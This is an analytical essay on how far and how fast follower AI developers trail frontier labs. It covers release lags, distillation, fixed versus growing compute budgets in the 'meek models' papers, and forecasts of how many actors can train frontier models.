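Lags measured between release dates can understate how far behind followers are, because leaders may hold their models back for longer. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later. A follower that matched o3 four months after its release would have been almost eight months behind the announcement, although OpenAI may have kept improving the model in between. Followers have less reason to wait. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. If a leader held a model for three months before release and a follower held one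 for half a month, a measured lag of four months would really be six and a half.

Epoch AI points out that leading developers hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Those models don't appear in the ECI. A developer with a model good enough to speed up AI research would have an obvious reason to keep it in-house for a while. Followers could not distil it, and outsiders might not know it existed.

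The measurements also cover only models that followers have already matched. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI's finding of a four-to-seven-month gap doesn't show how long open models will take to match them.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Anson Ho doubts that any of these shortcuts lets a developer compete at the frontier with a tenth of the leader's compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A shortcut can narrow that gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If a new method makes everyone's compute twice as productive, the leader still has a tenfold advantage.

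A follower can overtake the leaders only by inventing better methods. Scarce compute gives poorer developers a reason to take risks on ideas that save it, and DeepSeek has found several good ones. But promising ideas need testing at scale, which favours richer developers. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

Leaders can copy followers too, for example by reading DeepSeek's papers. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, and the frontier would gain another 3 or 4 points on the ECI in that time at its recent pace. Followers also still have to do research, because MiniMax and Z.ai use several times as much compute for experiments and other development work as for final runs.

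I find this last piece of evidence less convincing than the others. Nobody knows what the two companies would have had to spend without copying, so it may still have saved them both a lot of money.

Distillation favours followers, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Followers can also gain from other firms' research. Ho cites economists' estimates that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, but a benefit of that size could hardly replace nine-tenths of a developer's compute.

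The lag figures roughly fit this view. Ho and colleagues find that, with methods held constant, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points on the ECI on average, so an 8-point gap is like having about an eighth of the leader's compute. The figures do not suggest that shortcuts have cancelled the leaders' advantage.

A follower that always stays six months behind the leader will still reach every level of capability the leader reaches, six months later. Ho's argument is therefore good evidence that poorer developers won't reach a takeoff threshold first, but much weaker evidence that they won't reach it at all. The lag could grow, because American developers are building data centres much faster than Chinese ones can, and because leaders can use their best models to speed up research before anyone else has access to them.

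### How much of the catching up is distillation

Nobody outside the companies knows how much they train on the outputs of rivals' models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much data as DeepSeek used to distil R1. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks this is enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Comparing the words that different models overuse can suggest which models were trained on which others' outputs. DeepSeek seems, from such comparisons, to have switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, but this is weak evidence, since there are similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

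The dispute over Kimi K3 was more heated but settled little. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3. A Moonshot employee replied that the company would then have had to train a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Other AI experts complained that officials had offered no evidence.

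The reply is a good defense against the charge that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out a late round of post-training on those answers or distillation from earlier Claude models. Fable had also been available for a few days in June, before US export controls interrupted access.

K3's uneven abilities are another clue. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well it could turn flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that had learned mostly from Claude's answers would probably be weak in this area, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But a model given less reinforcement learning on hacking would have the same weakness.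 Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips. If he is right, some of K3's strength came from compute.

CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Z.ai then made its next model, GLM-5.3, better at hacking through post-training alone. If the leading developers block answers that would teach a model to hack, distillation from their models is unlikely to explain much of that improvement.

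A rough calculation gives some idea of how large the contribution could be. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and took about an eleventh of the training compute, according to figures that Epoch AI published with its lag estimate. Its ECI score was 1.8 points lower, which accounts for a factor of about 1.6. If methods improve 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, they would account for a further factor of 3 over that time. That leaves a factor of about 2.4:

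11.4 ÷ 1.6 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.4

If methods improved only 2.8-fold a year, the remaining factor would be about 4.4. This factor reflects distillation, but also other kinds of copying, training for benchmarks and errors in the inputs, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative. Still, the result fits the view that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, not a hundredfold.

### A replica for $5 million

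Matsuoka's July 2026 scenario, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, projects that followers' costs will fall much further. In it, a developer in 2030 can reach "previous-frontier" capability for about $5 million by applying reinforcement learning and distillation to an open-weight model. The quality of today's open models offers some support for this. GLM-5.2 ranked third among all available models on one widely used index soon after its release, at about a sixth of the price of closed rivals.

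The scenario's figures for 2030, for frontier runs as well as replicas, follow from a few assumptions. Frontier compute grows 2.5-fold a year, while the price of compute falls 25% a year, or 10% if memory chips stay scarce. A replica costs $40 million in 2026 and gets 40% cheaper every year:

frontier run, memory prices recover: $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ ≈ $18 billion

frontier run, memory stays scarce: $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.90)⁴ ≈ $38 billion

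replica: $40 million × 0.60⁴ ≈ $5 million

Both the $40 million and the 40% are inputs to the scenario, not findings. Together they imply a steep fall in the relative cost of a replica, from about 1/38 of the cost of a frontier run now to between 1/3,600 and 1/7,400 by 2030, even though the model it has to match keeps getting better. If the ratio stayed at 1/38, a replica in 2030 would cost about $500 million or $1 billion.

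The $5 million also excludes the cost of training the open-weight model that the follower builds on. If the cost of a fixed level of capability keeps falling 4.2-fold a year, $5 million in 2030 would be about enough to train a 2026 frontier model from scratch. To get a newer model for that price, a follower would need another developer to have spent far more and released the weights. It would also need access to stronger models for distillation, which their owners could restrict.

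The scenario could still be right about the market for ordinary AI services, where a model a year or two old is often good enough. It is less likely to hold in a takeoff. If the leader stopped selling access when it crossed the threshold, a follower could still build the replica, but it would have to pay for more of the work itself and would finish later.

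## Whether a spending lead keeps its value

A follower that can't copy, download or steal a leading model has to rely on its own budget. If the largest training runs keep getting 3.5 times as expensive every year, a developer that never raises its spending will face a rival spending 12 times as much after two years and about 500 times as much after five. Researchers at MIT have argued that such a developer will eventually draw level in capability on some measures but never on others.

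### A thousand dollars against a growing budget

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach and colleagues, argues that developers with small budgets can catch up. It imagines two developers that both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends $1,000 on every model, and these are the "meek" models. The other raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, which is the historical fivefold annual growth in training compute divided by the 1.4-fold annual growth in what a dollar of hardware can do. Both developers benefit from the better hardware and from methods that improve 2.8-fold a year. Effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year on the fixed budget and 3.92 × 3.57 = 14-fold a year on the growing one.

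Putting these rates into the scaling law for loss gives the gap after t years, where C₀ is the compute both developers start with:

gap in loss = A(3.92ᵗ·C₀)^(−α) − A(14ᵗ·C₀)^(−α)

The floor of the law is the same for both developers, so it cancels. With the paper's values of 1,070 for A and 0.155 for α, the gap develops like this:

| Years | Growing budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Gap |
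|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

Both losses are heading for zero, and the big spender gets close to it first. In the early years its extra money buys large reductions that the $1,000 developer can't match. Later it has almost nothing left to reduce, while cheaper chips and better methods are still improving the $1,000 model. The gap is widest when both losses are falling at the same speed. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the date:

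t = ln[ln(g_h·g_alg·g_i) ÷ ln(g_h·g_alg)] ÷ (α·ln g_i)

Here g_h, g_alg and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, methods and investment. With the paper's values,

t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658 ÷ 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

*The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, a summary by Murray from MIT's business school, puts the peak at "roughly five years", which doesn't match the formula.

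The formula does not include the starting budget, so the gap peaks 3.3 years after any given budget was enough for a leading model. A budget of $1,000 was enough in 2017, and the $40 million that GPT-4's final run cost was enough in March 2023. A developer that had spent $40 million on each model since then would therefore have been furthest behind in mid-2026. Its gap would also be small, because the peak gap is 24% of the reducible loss at the start, or less than 0.04 for a model of GPT-4's size.

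The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected value of 0.178 brings it forward to 2.9 years, while the much flatter law of Kaplan and colleagues delays it to about 10 years. Whether spending keeps growing matters much less. When Gundlach and colleagues stopped the growth in investment after five years, the gap hardly changed, because by then the extra money was buying so little.

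### The evidence for catching up

Gundlach and colleagues checked their argument against scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models. The score of the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been getting closer to that of the best model at any price. But this compares what customers can buy at different prices, and customers can use a model that somebody else paid to train.

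The evidence on training budgets was weaker. The team had no figures for training compute, so they used parameter count as a rough substitute. By that measure the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data "inconclusive". The formula predicted that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters would be widest around 2027, but the largest gap on the leaderboard came in 2023–2024. Parameter count is also a poor guide to spending, because developers now train small models on far more data than before and often distil them from larger ones.

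Later studies give mixed evidence on whether a spending lead keeps its value. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' new models with the models they replaced, one type of ability at a time. An extra point of ability in the old model predicts only 0.36 extra points in the new one, so developers improve most where they were weak. Some of this pattern is probably noise, because an ordinary score tends to follow an unusually bad one. By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute, and concludes that developers without enough compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

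A small gap in loss can also hide a large difference in ability. Arithmetic makes up very little of ordinary text, for example, so a model that has learned it may have only a slightly lower loss than one that hasn't. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The number is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. They take the rise in this number as a sign that the models are becoming alike. But at year 10 in the table the judge would need only 30 tokens, or about one sentence, though a human reader would need far more.

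### Bounded and unbounded measures

A year later Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, showed how much the first result depended on measuring capability by loss. They treat any measure of performance as a smooth function P(C) of effective compute that never falls as compute rises. One developer's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the other's by a larger factor b. The measure is "meek" if the gap eventually closes, whatever the growth rates and the starting point:

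P(bᵗ·C₀) − P(aᵗ·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

If the gap doesn't close, the measure is "mighty".

On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between two developers' scores eventually shrinks, because both scores keep rising towards the same limit. In the "Secret Sauce" data, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The log-odds of a score s are ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). A tenfold compute lead therefore adds 19 percentage points for a model that would otherwise score 50%, 5 points at 90% and half a point at 99%.

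The same lead looks undiminished in log-odds, which have no upper limit. For measures without a limit, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Taking one logarithm of the two developers' compute leaves a gap that grows every year:

log(bᵗ·C₀) − log(aᵗ·C₀) = t·log(b ÷ a)

Taking a second one leaves a gap that settles at a constant:

log log(bᵗ·C₀) − log log(aᵗ·C₀) → log(log b ÷ log a)

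With the growth rates of the $1,000 example, that constant is 0.66. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) ÷ log log C falls to zero. The proof assumes that the measure's slope against log log C eventually moves in only one direction.

Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 when compute increases a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The ECI grows much faster, gaining about 9 points with every tenfold increase in compute, so the bigger spender keeps an advantage on it. If a rival's spending grew 3.57-fold each year, a developer on a fixed budget would fall another 5 points behind annually.

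That could not go on forever, since by year 20 the rival in the table would be spending about as much as the world's annual output. If its spending levelled off, the gap on the ECI would stop growing but would not shrink.

### Two software engineers

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two engineers who use AI to write code, a checker and a delegator. The checker has to review the code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. The delegator wants to hand over the longest job the AI can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. The checker's success rate can't go above 100%, but the length of the delegator's job has no limit.

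The paper applies this to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It assumes that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and that a developer still spending what GPT-4 cost moves along the same trend at 55% of the speed. Working through the paper's constants gives these figures:

| March of | Four-hour tasks completed, leader | Four-hour tasks completed, fixed budget | Time horizon, leader | Time horizon, fixed budget |
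|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 47% | 18% | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes |
| 2028 | 87% | 41% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 2033 | 99.9% | 92% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

Fogelson and colleagues describe the projection as stylised, and its figures for 2033 are not a forecast. For the checker, the leader's advantage grows from 29 points to 46, then shrinks to 8 by 2033, when the cheap model is nearly as good. But the delegator can give the leader's model a job that would take a person seven years, and the cheap model only a job that would take less than two weeks.

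Both columns follow from the same errors. Suppose a task has n steps and the model fails each one with a small probability ε. The longest task it can finish with probability q has about

n ≈ −ln(q) ÷ ε

steps. Halving ε from 0.01% to 0.005% raises the success rate on a 100-step task only from 99.0% to 99.5%, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. Errors fall as a power of compute, so the possible length rises as a power of compute, and a growing lead in spending produces a growing lead in length.

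### Reaching a threshold and winning a contest

The takeoff threshold is a fixed level, so in this respect it resembles the checker's four-hour task. However hard it is, a developer on a fixed budget will get there as long as chips and methods keep improving for everyone. If the leader takes T years from the time when the two budgets were equal, the other developer takes

T × ln b ÷ ln a = T × ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92 ≈ 1.93T

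In the table of losses, the leader reaches 0.110 after 5 years and the $1,000 developer reaches it after 9.7, a lag of 4.7 years. The lag would be twice as long for a loss the leader reached after 10 years. The follower therefore falls further behind in years even as the two losses converge, because each year of progress comes to lower the loss by too little to see.

A completely fixed budget is an extreme case. A follower that always spent a tenth as much as the leader would reach every threshold, however high, about ten months after the leader. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that when a capability only has to reach a fixed level, export controls on chips delay a rival but don't stop it.

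Reaching a capability late may not help an actor much if it then competes with those that reached it earlier. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer has no useful advantage over it against human opponents, but the supercomputer still wins when the two machines play each other.

Experiments with board games show how much compute is worth in a contest like that. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar rule for Connect Four and Pentago. If player i has compute Cᵢ and its opponent has Cⱼ, its expected score, with a draw counting as half a win,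 is

1 ÷ (1 + (Cⱼ ÷ Cᵢ)^0.55)

Only the ratio matters, so enormous improvements by both players don't help the weaker one. If one player's spending grows 3.57-fold a year while the other's stays fixed, the bigger spender would expect 67% of the points after one year, 89% after three and 97% after five, even though the gap in loss has already begun to shrink by then.

The advantage from extra compute disappears once both sides play perfectly. On the largest Hex board Jones used, nine cells by nine, a single consumer graphics card could train a perfect player in under three hours, and more compute brought no further benefit. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so extra compute keeps helping for much longer in harder games. Nobody knows how long it would keep helping rival AI systems competing in business, hacking or war. Attack and defence may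 also depend on different abilities, so even a large general lead might not decide the outcome.

A contest can also reward a tiny lead. If a government gives its whole contract to the best model, the leader wins all of it even when the runner-up is almost as good. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their theorems don't cover such rewards, because the reward depends on everyone's capability at once.

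### New training methods

Gundlach and colleagues argue that loss converges because all models learn to predict the same human text, which contains only so much to learn. They are unsure whether this holds when a model learns by reinforcement or from AI-generated data, because such a model can acquire skills that no human has. Two developers' models could then learn different things and have no common minimum loss to converge on.

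Research on reinforcement learning has since supported part of this worry. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how a model's success rate on mathematics problems rises with training. The success rate followed an S-curve with a ceiling. A ceiling by itself favours followers, but its height depended on the training recipe. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

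The theorem about bounded measures assumes that both developers are on the same curve. If the follower's recipe has a lower ceiling, the follower cannot close the gap with compute alone and must find or copy the better recipe. Copying can be quick, and richer developers can also copy from poorer ones. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, took the precision fix from a paper by MiniMax, a much poorer company.

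Early results may not reveal whether there is a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted two laws to the first 200 steps of their training runs, one that levels off and one that keeps rising with log compute. Both fitted almost perfectly. When the team continued to step 350, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the law that keeps rising, while one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. A percentage score has to level off eventually, but these curves give little indication of when, or of whether the underlying skill will level off too.

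### If methods don't help everyone equally

The fixed-budget developer in these models gets every improvement in methods without ever paying for research. Fogelson and colleagues accept that leaders can keep methods secret and that some methods work better at large scale, but they argue that neither changes the long-run result unless shared progress stops completely.

This is correct for bounded measures, but the lead can take many years to shrink. Suppose the $1,000 developer's methods improved only about 1.35-fold a year, the slow rate that Gundlach and colleagues thought possible for very small training runs, while the big spender's effective compute still grew 14-fold a year. The gap in loss would then peak after 4.6 years instead of 3.3, and the peak would be twice as high. After ten years the gap would be 0.30 instead of 0.09.

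This assumption would matter more in a takeoff, because most new methods would come from the leader's own AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better method helps only a developer with enough training compute to use it. In that case, a sudden improvement in methods would do little for a follower with few chips, even if every detail leaked. It would also help the leader less, because the leader would soon need more chips to make further progress. But the same paper suggests that AI systems told to improve themselves on a fixed amount of compute might learn to make much better use of small training runs, and a follower would benefit from stealing methods of that kind.

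## Who can train a frontier model now

In those models, a developer converts its budget directly into training compute. In practice, it has to buy chips and electricity and hire people to get that compute. This affects the third premise of the argument for few actors, that only a few will be able to afford to reach the takeoff threshold. Nobody knows how much that will cost, but the number of developers who can train a frontier model today gives a starting point for estimating how many could afford it.

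The number of actors able to train a frontier model depends on what "able" means. It could mean having the money, having the chips and the power to run them, having the staff and methods to use them well, or having already trained such a model. An actor that meets one of these criteria may not meet the next.

### A developer that rented out its chips

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third on a popular leaderboard. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could contest the market. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

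In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier that year, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has the computing power of roughly 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. Anthropic says the data centre draws more than 300 megawatts.

Musk's explanation for renting out Colossus 1 was that the company had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). A month later, Bloomberg attributed the decision to delays in the connection between Colossus 1 and SpaceX's other sites, and to mismatched chips (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). A fuller account of the Bloomberg report adds that the other two sites were more than ten miles away and that Colossus 1 contained several generations of Nvidia chips (卜, *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*).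 In a training run that spans many machines, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. The two explanations are compatible, since a company would move training away from a site that was poorly suited to it.

SpaceX had the money and chips to train a frontier model, but half of those chips were poorly suited to its largest training runs. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing power to the two companies, and that Musk was warning this might be more profitable than developing new AI. SpaceX is still competing, since it has kept its newer sites for its own models.

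Anthropic, by contrast, had a leading model and fast-growing revenue but owned very little hardware. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, roughly twice the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for training runs. The actual price is lower by an unknown amount because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2. Musk reserved the right to take the computing back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, so a developer that rents can lose its chips while it still has the money, the staff and the model.

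The third stage, staff and methods, is the hardest to measure from outside. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. If the 61-fold figure is right, a developer with the worst methods and OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would get no further than one with the best methods and under 30,000. Most developers will differ by much less, and errors in the compute estimates probably widen the range. A newcomer can gain some of the missing knowledge by hiring, though the leaders can usually pay more.

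### Who has the chips

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column compares each estimate with Epoch AI's reference figure for all AI chips operating worldwide at the time, about 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
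| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The order at the top is uncertain. OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer ones because the company disclosed its total power capacity. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing, but it rents much of that to customers and uses some of the rest for search, advertising and similar products, so Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's share. Meta's figure is uncertain for the same reason. Microsoft and Amazon might also belong in the table, because little is known about the size of their internal efforts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

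Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers, has enough chips to repeat the training of Grok-3, a model from early 2025, in about five weeks. That run took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. SpaceXAI has 615,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and the five-week figure assumes 25% utilisation. At the same utilisation, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about 47,000 H100-equivalents. The world had roughly 10 million outside these five developers, enough in principle for about 200 such runs at once, although their owners have other uses for most of them.

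Epoch AI's table has no Chinese developers, and there is no comparable estimate for them. By number of models, China is level with the United States or slightly ahead. In one sample of 164 "frontier" models released in 2025, 79 came from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper also measures concentration with a standard index, the sum of the squares of all producers' percentage shares, which is 10,000 when there is only one producer. The index for developers was about 490 in 2025, roughly the value for 20 developers with equal shares. The index for countries was about 5,539 in 2026, slightly above the value of 5,000 for two countries with equal shares.

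A sample with 164 frontier models in one year defines "frontier" broadly, and a count of releases doesn't show how much computing went into each model. Revenue gives some idea of what Chinese developers can afford. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Some of the six belong to large companies with other income, so the gap in budgets is probably smaller than the gap in AI revenue.

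Few states have tried to train such a model themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that countries have been divided into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited only to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Many governments could pay to join a higher group. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the working unit of frontier computing in 2026 at a cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts. But if those are H100s, as the price and power suggest, 100 days of training at 25% utilisation comes to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of what Grok-3 took. A government that bought the cluster this year would be well behind where xAI was in early 2025, and would still need to recruit researchers.

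### Models above a fixed line

Actors are easiest to count under the fourth sense of "able". Epoch AI lists models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The list has 33 models from 12 developers. Seven of the developers are American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection) and three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now Z.ai). The other two are France's Mistral and the Saudi national oil company, Aramco, which is the closest to a state actor of the 12.

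The list's newest entries date from mid-2025, so the count of 12 is a minimum for late 2026. Epoch AI also could not rule out another 22 models. A FLOP threshold also excludes developers with efficient methods, such as DeepSeek, which is not on the list because V3 used only about a third of the threshold compute.

The list includes 12 developers if the threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP, but only five if it is set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute. Only six models have an estimate within a factor of ten of Grok-3's, the largest, and they come from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the same five developers as in the table of chips. Meta qualifies only through Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI made the estimate. Eight models on the list have no numerical estimate, but they can't add a developer because OpenAI and Google made all of them.

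The difference between the two lines matters for reading forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predict that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They reach this in four steps:

1. They project the world's total computing for AI. One source implied growth of 6.3-fold a year and another 3.4-fold. They gave the second three times the weight of the first, which makes about 4.1-fold.
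2. They assign 40% of that computing to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, serving customers and other uses.
3. They assume that the largest run of each year takes between about 5% and 50% of all training compute, most often around 16%.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They then draw models at random until each size class has used up its share.

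One forecast puts the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. The range comes from repeating the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and that number hardly changes. The median is 14 to 16 in every year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of about 6 to 35. The numbers above therefore don't imply that there will be many frontier developers.

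A simplified version of their method explains both results. Let s be the largest model's share of all training compute, and suppose that models between 10% and 20% of the largest size get as much compute in total as those between 80% and 90%, which is close to the historical pattern. The number of models a year within a factor of x of the largest is then

N = ln(x) ÷ s

With a share of 16% and a factor of ten, N is 2.3 ÷ 0.16, or about 14. N doesn't depend on total compute, so if the industry grows a hundredfold and the largest run still takes 16% of the total, there are still about 14 models near the frontier. For a fixed compute threshold, x is the ratio of the largest run to the threshold, and it grows every year. About 14 new models a year pass the threshold when the largest run is ten times its size, and about 29 do when the largest run is a hundred times its size.

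The steady number of models near the frontier therefore depends mostly on what is assumed about s, the largest run's share of the total, and there is little evidence about s. The largest run took 46% of the recorded total in 2020 and 15% in 2022. The formula gives fewer than five models near the frontier if the share is 50%, and 46 if it is 5%. Kumar and Manning weighted their forecast towards low shares because they expected the number of developers to grow, so the forecast isn't evidence that it will grow.

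They tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% intervals. This is limited evidence for the method, because they had set its inputs using data from the same years. The count since then is so far consistent with their forecast of 32 to 64 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2025. Epoch AI had already found 33 by the middle of that year.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the other end. It projects the size of the largest run from spending on hardware, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then projects the number of notable models a year, which has grown 18% annually, and spreads them below the largest run in the historical pattern. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the two forecasts compare as follows:

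| By the end of | Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median scenario | Epoch AI, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 | not given |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 | 10 and 80 |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 | not given |
| 2029 | not given | over 200 | about 60 and 500 |

The two forecasts agree fairly well for 2026, but Epoch AI's median for 2027 is at the top of the other forecast's range. Both draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In mid-2025 the database had only two models with estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers have published less about their training since, so it is hard to tell which forecast is more accurate.

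Neither forecast estimates the number of developers, and Epoch AI leaves that for later work. The 33 models on its list came from 12 developers, or nearly three each. At roughly that rate, 14 to 16 models near the frontier would come from five or six developers, and the range of 6 to 35 models would imply two to 13 developers. Epoch AI's conservative scenario similarly has one or two developers producing three models a year near the frontier.

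### If the price rises tenfold

Counts at today's prices don't show how many actors would remain at a higher one. That depends on how unequal budgets are. Large fortunes, firms and cities often follow a power law, so suppose that the number of actors able to spend more than B is proportional to B^(−β). A tenfold rise in price then multiplies the number of actors by 10^(−β). A small β means that many of those who can pay a little can also pay a lot. Starting from 12 actors:

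| Price | Actors left if β = 0.5 | Actors left if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 | 12 |
| 10 times as high | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 times as high | 1.2 | 0.12 |

The last figure means roughly a one-in-nine chance that anyone could pay. A hundredfold rise therefore leaves a single actor with one value of β and probably none with the other.

Epoch AI's list gives a rough idea of which value of β is closer. Twelve developers have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and two of them, xAI and Anthropic, have passed 10²⁶ by its estimates. A drop from 12 developers to two for a tenfold increase in compute implies a β of 0.78. If OpenAI and Google have also passed 10²⁶ with models that Epoch has no estimate for, the count is four and β is 0.48. These figures treat FLOP as a stand-in for money and mix runs from different years, so they only suggest that the values in the two columns are a reasonable range.

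Budgets also grow, and if they all grow as fast as the price, the number of actors stays the same. If the price rises 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, and budgets grow 2.5-fold, the number of actors is multiplied each year by (2.5 ÷ 3.5)^β. After five years, the price would have risen about 500-fold, and 12 actors would have become about five if β is 0.5 or about two if β is 1.

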